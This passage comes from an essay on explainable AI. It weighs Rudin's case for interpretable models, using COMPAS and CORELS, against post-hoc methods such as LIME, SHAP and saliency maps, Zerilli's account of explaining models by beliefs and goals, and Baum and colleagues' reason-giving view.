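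Rudin thinks this is the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores fairly well by using race even if COMPAS does not. A defendant told "you are high risk because you are black" would then have a false account of how the score was calculated. COMPAS might still be unfair to black defendants, but a court would have to look for the unfairness in the variables COMPAS does use. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions".

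Opaque tools also cause practical problems. A judge often knows things that a risk score leaves out, and has to decide how much they matter. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks have a 1 percent chance of mistyping each fact, independently of the others, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

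Rudin doesn't think counterfactuals solve the problem either. A lender could tell an applicant to reduce a debt by $5,000 or to find a job that pays $500 more a week, but the lender doesn't know which would be easier for that person.

Her alternative is to make readability part of the training. For models made of if-then rules, the computer searches for the model f that minimizes

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

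The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The search is hard because there are many possible lists of rules, but an algorithm called CORELS found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The resulting model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Anyone who reads these rules can see that the model uses sex, and can object to that.

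A readable model can be long. Rudin describes a lender's model that could have hundreds of clauses joined by "or", any one of which is enough for a refusal. The lender only has to show an applicant the clause that applied. The invented scorer has the same form. For a 22-year-old with one conviction, "you are under 25" is a short explanation, and we know it is exactly true to the process because we can read the rule.

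### How LIME and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a single prediction by any model, using nothing but the model's outputs. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms people understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image, even if the model uses something else.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing words or greying out patches at random.
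3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that gets smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using at most K words or patches. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

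Here f is the opaque model, x is the case, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of which parts are present. The weight πₓ(z) makes errors near the case count for more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and in this version it is zero for up to K features and infinite beyond that.

Rudin's formula, like LIME's, adds an error term to a penalty for size. But CORELS measures error against what happened to people, and it produces the model that a court would use. LIME measures error against the opaque model's outputs near one case, and the opaque model stays in use.

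LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right 94 percent of the time on held-out data, so someone who looked only at its accuracy would have trusted it. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

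The weights in step 4 can greatly change an explanation, as the invented scorer shows. For a 22-year-old with four convictions, LIME can remove the fact that they are under 25, the fact that they have three or more convictions, or both. The scorer flags every version except the one with neither fact. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives each fact a coefficient of 0.5. But if removing one fact cuts a version's weight to a tenth, and removing both cuts it to a hundredth, each coefficient falls to about 0.09. As the neighbourhood shrinks, both coefficients go to zero, because the scorer still flags this person when only one fact is missing. So, depending on the weights, LIME may show that both facts matter a good deal or that neither does. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of LIME, warns more generally that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty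 in how LIME fits its explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues admit that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. They ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, and they note that even this may be impossible. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of image patches can't explain why.

SHAP is a similar method with a firmer mathematical basis. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and several other methods all produce explanations of the form

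g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ,

where φ₀ is a starting value, each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each φ is that feature's score. They proved that only one way of assigning scores has three properties:

- The starting value and the scores add up to the model's output for the case.
- Absent features get a score of zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

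The Shapley method of dividing credit produces these scores. LIME's scores need not have the first property. In the example with equal weights, LIME's starting value is 0.25 and its total is 1.25, but the scorer's output is 1.

SHAP starts from the model's average output, which is 0.5 here because the scorer flags 50 of the 100 people. For a 22-year-old with one conviction, being under 25 gets a score of about 0.67 and the short record gets about −0.17, which brings the total to 1. The second score is negative because the scorer flags only 10 of the 60 people with fewer than three convictions. Yet nothing in the scorer's rule lowers a person's risk because their record is short. The scores add up correctly, but they partly describe how the scorer's outputs are distributed among these 100 people.

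Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computing when there are many features, so people usually approximate them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit score for which two approximate SHAP runs, differing only in their random seed, identify different features as important. An applicant could therefore get two different explanations even though neither the model nor the application had changed.

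### What output fidelity can hide

Suppose a parole office explains the invented scorer with the rule "it flags people with three or more convictions". Like the "long record" explanation, this rule matches the scorer for 90 of the 100 people but for only 10 of the 20 under 25. It fails for all ten young people with fewer than three convictions, so the overall figure of 90 percent is no use to them. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degrees, for example by assessing it separately for different regions of the input. They think strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" researchers will probably never find, because an explanation that simplifies a model has to lose information. If that's right, showing that a method sometimes fails tells us little, and showing where it fails would be more useful. The office could then offer the rule only to people aged 25 or over.

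Checking each group separately still tests only the outputs. Suppose one wing of the prison houses everyone under 25 and nobody else, and the scorer uses a person's wing but not their age. The explanation "under 25, or three or more convictions" still matches the scorer's output for all 100 people, and therefore for every group among them. It has perfect output fidelity but misdescribes the process, because it cites age instead of wing.

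The mistake could matter to a prisoner. If the prison lowers the wing's age limit to 21, a 22-year-old with one conviction moves out and the scorer stops flagging them, although anyone relying on the explanation would expect the flag to remain. A prisoner who appealed on the ground that age is an unfair criterion would be challenging something the scorer doesn't use. We could detect the error by testing invented people, such as a 22-year-old in the main wing, but only if we thought to vary the wing separately from age. Real records wouldn't reveal it, because age and wing always match in them.

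Zerilli accepts explanations that misdescribe the inner process, as long as they reliably track what the system does. That may not be enough in Rudin's race example, because a surrogate that tracks the scores well could lead a court to look for the wrong kind of discrimination.

### Explanations that only look right

Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations matters most when people can't tell from the model itself how it works. They describe a system trained to write explanations from examples that people wrote. Its explanations will sound like a person's, but nothing in the training ensures that they describe how the model made its decision. People can't fix this by rating the explanations for faithfulness, because they would already need to know how the model made its decision, which is what the explanations are meant to show.

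One common alternative is to delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they don't necessarily endorse. It fails for the scorer's decision about the 22-year-old with four convictions. Deleting "under 25" doesn't change the decision, so the test would wrongly count against an explanation that cites it.

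Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, are a clearer case of explanations that look right. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same and, like the heat map of the labelled apple, don't show what the network does with the highlighted pixels.

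In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the trained model at all. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change. Maps based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. They looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

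In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted parts of the images that a person would find sensible. They also tested integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues. After they randomized the weights in several blocks of a network, the method's map of a bird still looked like a bird. The ranking of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

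*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 study, confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomization, but found that the results depend on how researchers randomize the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published later that year, showed that the results also depend on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test, so its 2018 failure doesn't prove that it is always insensitive to the model. The study also notes that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

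Passing the test proves even less, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the network does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of HiT, an image classifier built to be interpretable, change a great deal when its weights are random. It concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, which isn't enough to support that conclusion.

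The test was still worth running on a model of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg object to Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody checks it. Experiments have cast doubt, for example, on researchers' earlier belief that a network's attention patterns provided a built-in explanation. The objection is weaker against a list of three rules, which a person can work through by hand, than against a neural network with a readable component attached.

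### Whether simple models predict as well

Rudin's proposal would be hard to accept if interpretable models made much worse predictions. She calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as age, income or number of arrests).

The three CORELS rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Florida data. This is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin believes that people could read it if the company published it. Comparisons between learning methods are better evidence. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, cites three studies in which many different algorithms did about equally well at predicting reoffending.

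In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that it performed as well as the opaque models. Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them brought significant gains.

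Other evidence is a little less favourable. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and cites work by David Hand, who found that they often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. That is a good reason to try them first, but the lost predictive power could matter a great deal in a hospital.

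Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. A finite dataset usually can't single out one best model, so many different models will come close to the best accuracy. She calls them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and it is a plausible one. However, models in the set can disagree about individuals. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model they find most readable, but a prisoner whom the chosen model flags and an equally accurate one doesn't may still reasonably ask why the court chose the first.

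Recent work on tabular data supports a weaker version of Rudin's claim. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, the usual opaque competitor, which combines many decision trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. It also beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, so the simplest models did lose some accuracy. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) suggests that this may be partly because additive models miss cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, and this may also apply to inventors of interpretable models.

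Opaque models have also improved. A tabular foundation model is a large network that learns from many tables in advance so that it can make predictions about a new one. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), these models often do better than boosted trees. That doesn't refute Rudin, because an average gain across many tables may not carry over to parole or credit, where different methods have tended to perform alike. But matching XGBoost's accuracy no longer means matching that of the best available model. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats Rudin's case for readable models in high-stakes decisions and describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs an additive model.

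Rudin's claim is harder to defend for images, because a single pixel means nothing. Her group built networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. One such network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow partly because the bird's head resembles a typical head of that species, and the final answer is a weighted sum of such similarities. According to Rudin, these networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, so they are a more faithful explanation than a saliency map. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, and a user who sees two matching patches doesn't learn why the network matched them.

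In the later *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues list ten open challenges for the field, two of which concern disentangling neural networks so that separate parts stand for separate concepts. Gao and colleagues applied a similar idea to text by training sparse language models, which make particular behaviours easier to trace but don't make the whole model readable. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu doubt that a simple model of equal quality always exists. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but her examples came mostly from health records, criminal justice, energy and finance, so they provide less evidence about systems that read X-rays or doctors' notes.

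### What counts as simple

Rudin's proposal also requires a way to tell which models are interpretable. She accepts that interpretability has no single definition and that each field needs its own. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) compares two kinds of model that almost everyone considers easy to understand, and shows how difficult it is to define interpretability.

In a linear model, a given change in an input always has the same effect on the output, so a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every case in a group the same output, but you can't work out one group's output from another's. People understand a linear model by looking at its formula and a tree by looking at how it divides up the cases. Räz finds no mathematical property that makes both of them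 simple. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give every case the same output.

Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. It is not obvious how to weigh these against each other. For example, additive models allow almost any curve but no interactions, while the MARS method allows some interactions but builds them from straight pieces. MARS's formula for simplicity adds a penalty for using more variables to a penalty for splitting them more often, but Räz finds no theoretical justification for how it balances the two.

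Rudin's formula has the same problem. In the penalty λ × size, size is the number of rules in a rule list or the number of non-zero coefficients in a points system. We can use it to judge that three rules are simpler than four, but not whether three rules are simpler than a points system with five terms. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) makes a related objection to the assumption that simple models are interpretable by definition, and points out that linear regression is equivalent to a very simple neural network.

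Räz does not reject interpretability as a goal. He says that mathematicians prove different theorems in different ways but can still tell whether a proof is good. He also agrees with Rudin that, other things being equal, understanding a whole model is better than having local explanations of its predictions. His argument counts against a general ranking of models by simplicity, but much less against the judgement that three rules are easier to follow than a deep network.

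In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers the opacity of medical models a problem insofar as it threatens efforts to make sure that a model works for new patients and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. On that view, a hospital shouldn't prefer a model merely because it is simple, but should ask whether it serves those purposes better than an opaque model that has done well in trials.

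The difficulty of defining simplicity matters most for Rudin's proposed law. She suggests banning organisations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would have to define "interpretable", and companies that earn money from secret models would have a strong incentive to dispute the definition. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It also needs a definition, but an imprecise one would matter less, because a court could see that three rules do as well as 130 questions and decide for itself which to use.

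## The case for explaining decisions by beliefs and goals

A parole board can explain a refusal without describing what happened in its members' brains. It can say it believed the prisoner was likely to reoffend and wanted to protect the public, and the prisoner can then dispute the belief. Zerilli argues that explanations of this kind will often be good enough for machines' decisions too. If he is right, a court with an opaque model doesn't have to replace it with a readable one, as Rudin recommends, before it can give prisoners an explanation they can use in an appeal. His argument builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of why talking about beliefs and desires is so useful.

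### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and on what the thing is made of. It works for everything in principle, but applying it to a chess computer would mean calculating how electrons flow through the machine after each key press. The design stance ignores the materials and relies on how the parts work together, as when someone consults a diagram of a chainsaw. For the chess computer, it would mean following millions of lines of code.

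The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent that does what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. A chess computer "believes" that the pieces are in certain positions and that certain moves are legal, and it "wants" to win. An opponent can list the legal moves, perhaps 30 of them, rank them from best to worst, and predict that the computer will pick one of the top four. This rules out 26 moves without examining the computer's internals. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, but it takes little effort. The same beliefs and desires explain the move afterwards. Told that the computer moved its knight because that was the best move available, a competent player can judge whether the decision was good.

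Dennett counts something as an intentional system if people can usefully and extensively predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance. He doesn't require that anything inside a computer correspond to a belief. An alarm clock is too simple for the stance to be worth the trouble.

The opponent's prediction depends on the computer being good at chess. A badly written program might choose moves from the bottom of the list, and someone who treated it as a rational player would keep predicting the wrong moves. The same limitation affects Zerilli's use of the stance, because people often want explanations from models that may be making mistakes.

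### Human standards for machines

Zerilli starts from the fact that institutions give machines jobs that people used to do. He argues that when a model takes over part of a parole officer's work, we should hold it to the officer's standards unless there is a good reason not to, and we accept explanations from officers in terms of beliefs and goals. He adds that human brains and neural networks are opaque in the same way, so it makes little sense to demand a much deeper explanation of one than of the other. Other philosophers dispute this parity.

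The parity argument isn't enough on its own, since the explanations we accept from officials might themselves be inadequate. Zerilli therefore also argues that two properties are often enough to make an explanation usable, whoever or whatever made the decision. One is brevity. He imagines a council that bans tall buildings and could publish scans of each member's brain from the lead-up to the vote. Residents would learn far more from hearing that the majority wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed a ban was necessary. A full description of a neural network would be like the brain scans, and would obscure the one consideration that a prisoner might want to challenge.

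A short explanation can still be false, so Zerilli also requires that it track the system's behaviour. People who have the explanation should be able to predict what the system will do, including with inputs it has never processed. He doesn't think prediction is sufficient either, because somebody could use a perfect simulation of a decision-maker to predict every decision and still have no idea why the decision-maker made it.

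### Prediction run backwards

It isn't obvious why a prisoner who wants to understand a past decision should care about predicting future ones. Zerilli answers that explaining and predicting are the same problem worked in opposite directions. He borrows his notation from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for what to do in each situation:

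f(objective, environment) = policy

f⁻¹(policy) = objective, environment

We predict what an agent will do from its goals and the situation it faces. To explain what it did, we work back from the action to the goals and beliefs that would have led to it, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. We can then use prediction to check the explanation, because if the stated beliefs and goals produced the decision, we should be able to predict the decision from them.

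More than one set of beliefs and goals can explain the same decisions. A parole officer who refuses every application may believe that all prisoners are dangerous and want to protect the public, or may believe that most are harmless and want to avoid being blamed for releasing one who isn't. Both explanations predict the refusals perfectly, but only the first includes a belief about prisoners that an applicant would want to argue against.

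Zerilli recognises that hidden motives can spoil explanations of people, as when an officer is secretly connected to a prisoner and stands to gain from leniency. He thinks the problem doesn't arise for models that learn from labelled examples, because they are too simple to deceive anyone (an assumption that is harder to make about language models). Their goal is known, so only their beliefs have to be inferred. But different beliefs can also fit the same outputs. In the invented prison where everyone under 25 lives in one wing, "it believes that young people are risky" and "it believes that people in that wing are risky" predict the same flags.

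Zerilli is also vague about how accurate the predictions have to be. At one point he asks for accuracy significantly better than chance. The rule "it flags people under 25" meets that standard for the invented scorer, since it gets 70 of 100 people right and coin tosses would get about 50, but it is wrong about all 30 older people with long records. He later proposes that explanations of machines should be at least as accurate as those that officials give of their own decisions. That standard is more sensible, but he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well officials' stated reasons match their motives, in which case nobody can tell whether a given explanation meets it.

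Zerilli concludes that if an explanation is short and tracks a system's behaviour well, it doesn't matter if it is incomplete or even misrepresents the system's internal states.

### What a parole model believes

Zerilli applies the word "belief" to neural networks by analogy. He argues that something in a model's behaviour can have the same role in an explanation that a belief has when we explain a person's action. He doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs, though he means more than a figure of speech. He leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to a belief.

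His example is the small network that predicts reoffending from 80 inputs. Some of its "beliefs" are the inputs themselves, such as a prisoner's age and current offence. They are like the chess computer's beliefs about where the pieces are. Others are generalisations that the network picked up in training and stores across its weights, and the main task for explainable AI is to put these into words. Zerilli suggests, "very crudely", that they might include the following rules:

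- If the offence is more serious than m and the prisoner is older than b, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner's episode count is greater than n, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

He sets m at 8 on a ten-point scale and b at 21, and considers a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence is in category 7. The offence isn't serious enough for the first rule, and the prisoner has behaved well. As long as n is at least 1, a first offence doesn't trigger the second rule. All three rules give a low risk, so we can predict that the network will too.

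The example works because the rules agree. Take a well-behaved 30-year-old whose first offence is in category 9. The first rule now gives a high risk and the other two give a low one. If a single "high" is decisive, the network will flag this prisoner, and if the majority wins, it won't. Three rules with two possible results each can combine in eight ways, and they are unanimous in only two of them. To predict the other six, we would need to know how the network weighs one belief against another, and Zerilli's list doesn't include that. (His first rule also treats older prisoners as the riskier ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.)

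In a footnote, Zerilli says he expects many of these beliefs to hold only near a particular decision, and that they may contradict the system's more general beliefs. Local methods like LIME work this way, but it fits badly with the intentional stance, in which we predict behaviour by assuming that the agent is rational. The explanations given to a hundred prisoners might describe the same system as having a hundred slightly different sets of beliefs.

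An incomplete list of a tool's beliefs can still be useful to a prisoner. Suppose the tool associates being Hispanic, or having a sibling convicted of union picketing, with a high risk of crime. Zerilli points out that a prisoner who learned this could challenge their risk score in court without knowing anything else about the tool.

The model's desires are much less informative. A chess program's goal is to win and a thermostat's is to keep a room at a certain temperature, but a risk model's goal is just to reproduce the pattern of responses it learned. Zerilli admits that this comes close to "do what it does". He argues that the goal still matters, because we can't predict much about what a parole officer will do from the officer's beliefs about crime unless we also know that the officer's job is to assess prisoners. That's true, but everyone involved in a parole hearing already knows what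 the risk model is for.

### Does a short list of beliefs predict a real tool?

Zerilli offers one piece of evidence that a few beliefs can predict a real risk tool's output. He writes that COMPAS, a tool with 137 variables, turned out to be predictable from two, a person's age and number of previous convictions. He cites *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018).

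Dressel and Farid's study compared COMPAS with untrained people. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS 65 percent. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues object that the participants had unusual help, because the descriptions contained only relevant facts and the researchers told them after every answer whether they were right.

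Dressel and Farid also found that a simple linear model using only two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the two models were almost identical in accuracy and bias. Zerilli needs them to have given the same people the same scores, which doesn't follow from their similar accuracy and bias.

Two equally accurate models can make very different predictions. Suppose two models each make yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and each is right about 65 of them. They agree about everyone if they make the same 35 mistakes, but about only 30 people if they never make the same mistake. Two models trained for the same purpose will probably agree much more often than that minimum, but we can't work out how often from their accuracy alone.

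A better test is to train a simple model on COMPAS's own scores, as Tan, Caruana and colleagues did in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017). They fitted one readable model to the scores and another to what happened to the defendants. They first tried the method on tools whose workings were partly known. For a simple police scoring rule that gave three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others, the model fitted to the scores recovered the points exactly. For a Chicago police score, it gave weight to the eight features the police said they used and none to the eight they said they didn't.

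With COMPAS, the imitation model treated the number of prior offences much as the real outcomes warranted. But Tan and colleagues also tested whether the public data lacked something that COMPAS used. If COMPAS relies on a missing fact that helps to predict crime, both readable models should tend to make errors about the same people. The test indicated that at least one important feature was probably missing. A prisoner who learned only how COMPAS treats the facts in the public records would therefore probably not know all of its "belief system".

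Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, warn that missing features can also distort the beliefs we attribute to a tool. If age is correlated with answers that researchers can't see, a fitted model will use age as a substitute for those answers and give a wrong picture of how the tool uses age. They tried to avoid this by using the company's documentation for COMPAS, according to which only a person's age and age at first arrest can lower the score. People with no criminal history should then have the lowest score for their age. If COMPAS used age as documented, those scores would fall along a straight line when plotted against age.

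Rudin and colleagues estimate that each extra year of age lowers the underlying COMPAS score by 0.056 up to about 33, by 0.032 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. They also found that COMPAS seems to depend heavily on age and much less on criminal history, and that many people with long records had low scores. They can't verify their reconstruction because the formula is secret, and some of the low scores may come from errors in the data. If they are right, "it believes that people with long records are dangerous" would be a poor guide to how COMPAS scores people.

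Even the contrast between 2 variables and 137 is misleading. Holsinger and colleagues note that COMPAS collects information on many changeable circumstances but relatively few affect its risk score. The general score uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages, by the counts in Rudin and colleagues' paper. A formula of that size may well fit into a summary of a few sentences, but the two-variable result doesn't show that anyone has written one.

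### Wolves, huskies and snow

Finally, Zerilli argues that explainable AI already produces belief-style explanations. When a system labels a tumour malignant and points to similar tumours from its training data, he takes it to be explaining that it believes this tumour resembles others it believes to be malignant. Methods that vary one input at a time reveal which features the system takes as strong signs of a cat or a dog. His purest case comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME. In his account, they showed that a deep learning model trained on photographs of wolves and huskies told them apart by the snow in the background. He translates the result as "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf", which anyone can see is a bad reason.

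The experiment was a little different from his description. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on just 20 photographs. Its inputs came from an early layer of a neural network that Google had already trained, and at one point in the paper they loosely call the result a neural network. They also created the fault on purpose, choosing photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to see whether people would notice.

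In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled animals in photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in the snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer identified snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

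| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are big changes for such a small group, and they support Zerilli's view that a partial explanation can expose a bad decision. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The students also knew how classifiers go wrong, which most prisoners and loan applicants don't. LIME's explanations were marked images, and the sentence about believing that snow indicates a wolf is Zerilli's, so the study doesn't show that putting the explanation in terms of beliefs helped anyone.

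### When Zerilli wants a deeper explanation

Zerilli accepts that explaining decisions by beliefs and goals is sometimes not enough. The simplest case is when an explanation doesn't reliably predict what the system will do. Methods that list a few influential features will fail when many features matter equally, because a short list predicts badly and a full list is too long to understand.

He also suggests that we should expect deeper explanations from simpler systems, since what they do hardly resembles making a decision. Simple systems are also the ones whose workings people can follow. For a short list of rules, stating what the system "believes" already describes how it works, so the deeper explanation requires nothing extra.

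His most important exception concerns beliefs that people understand but can't evaluate. An example is the model that learned to give asthmatics a low risk of dying from pneumonia. The explanation "It believes that asthmatics are more likely to recover" is short and lets a doctor predict what the model will do. But the doctor can't tell whether to follow the model's recommendation without also knowing about the aggressive treatment behind those recoveries.

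Zerilli discusses this among the cases that need "design-level" explanations, but a better description of the model's design wouldn't have helped. The model contained no information about why asthmatics did well, so someone could have traced every calculation in it without finding out. Zerilli partly recognises this when he says that even a fairly rich explanation of a system may leave a reviewer unable to judge a surprising correlation. When nobody knows of a third factor that would explain the correlation, he thinks it would be rash to reject the system's finding merely because it seems odd.

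### What the word "belief" adds

Some explanations don't mention beliefs or goals. We can explain a linear regression by its weights, or a neural network by the effects of damaging part of it. Near the end of his argument, Zerilli changes what he has defended by conceding that such an explanation may be just as good for judging a decision. If it is as brief as a belief-style explanation and predicts as accurately, he says, "so much the better."

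The explanations "the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf" and "the classifier labels a picture 'wolf' when it contains snow" are about the same length and predict the same labels. By Zerilli's criteria they are equally good, so attributing a belief to the classifier adds nothing. He has defended the use of short explanations that predict well, whether or not they are psychological.

The intentional stance can let people predict things they haven't been told. In chess, for example, an opponent who knows only the rules and the goal can work out a good move in a position that nobody has seen before. But when a model is faulty, assuming that it is rational can lead people away from the right explanation. If we treated the wolf classifier as a rational agent that wanted to identify wolves, we would expect it to look at the animal. It relied on the snow instead, because Ribeiro and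 colleagues had chosen its training photographs to make that happen.

The language of beliefs and goals may still have a practical use. Courts and officials already argue about beliefs and aims, and Zerilli says that a prisoner deserves to be addressed as a fellow agent. If a prisoner is told that a tool treats a sibling's criminal conviction as a sign of danger, they can reply, as they would to an official, that this is no reason to keep anyone in prison. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reply more effectively to this kind of explanation than to a plain rule.

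### Reasons for the person who signs off

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a different argument for explaining a system by its reasons. Zerilli is mainly concerned with the person the system decides about, whereas Baum and colleagues are concerned with the official who receives the system's recommendation and has to take responsibility for what happens next.

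Baum and colleagues imagine a hiring system that rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. If the system is fully automatic, there may be nobody for her to blame. Many people helped to build, sell and install it, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this rejection. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues argue that employers can often close it by leaving the final decision to a person, whom they call Herbert. They allow exceptions, for example when a self-driving car has no time to consult anyone.

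Putting Herbert in charge isn't enough, though, because people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If someone turns on a light and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows an accredited system's recommendation with no way of knowing that the system is biased, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. An explanation could give him reason to suspect bias. Even if the system used her university, hobbies and postcode instead of her race, he might notice that the university is historically Black.

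The argument is strongest when Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among the top three candidates and the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he chooses will be arbitrary. He could ignore the system whenever they disagree, but then there would be no point in having it. Baum and colleagues admit that it might help him decide if either he or the system had a good track record. They reply that the two records may be equally good, and that it is often hard to tell whether past hiring decisions were right.

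Herbert needs to know the system's motivating reasons, the considerations that led to its recommendation. These may differ from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. If someone eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron, that supposed fact is their motivating reason but not a normative reason. Baum and colleagues apply the idea of motivating reasons to machines without assuming that machines are aware of anything. They take a system's motivating reason to be a piece of information, true or false, that has a certain role in producing its output.

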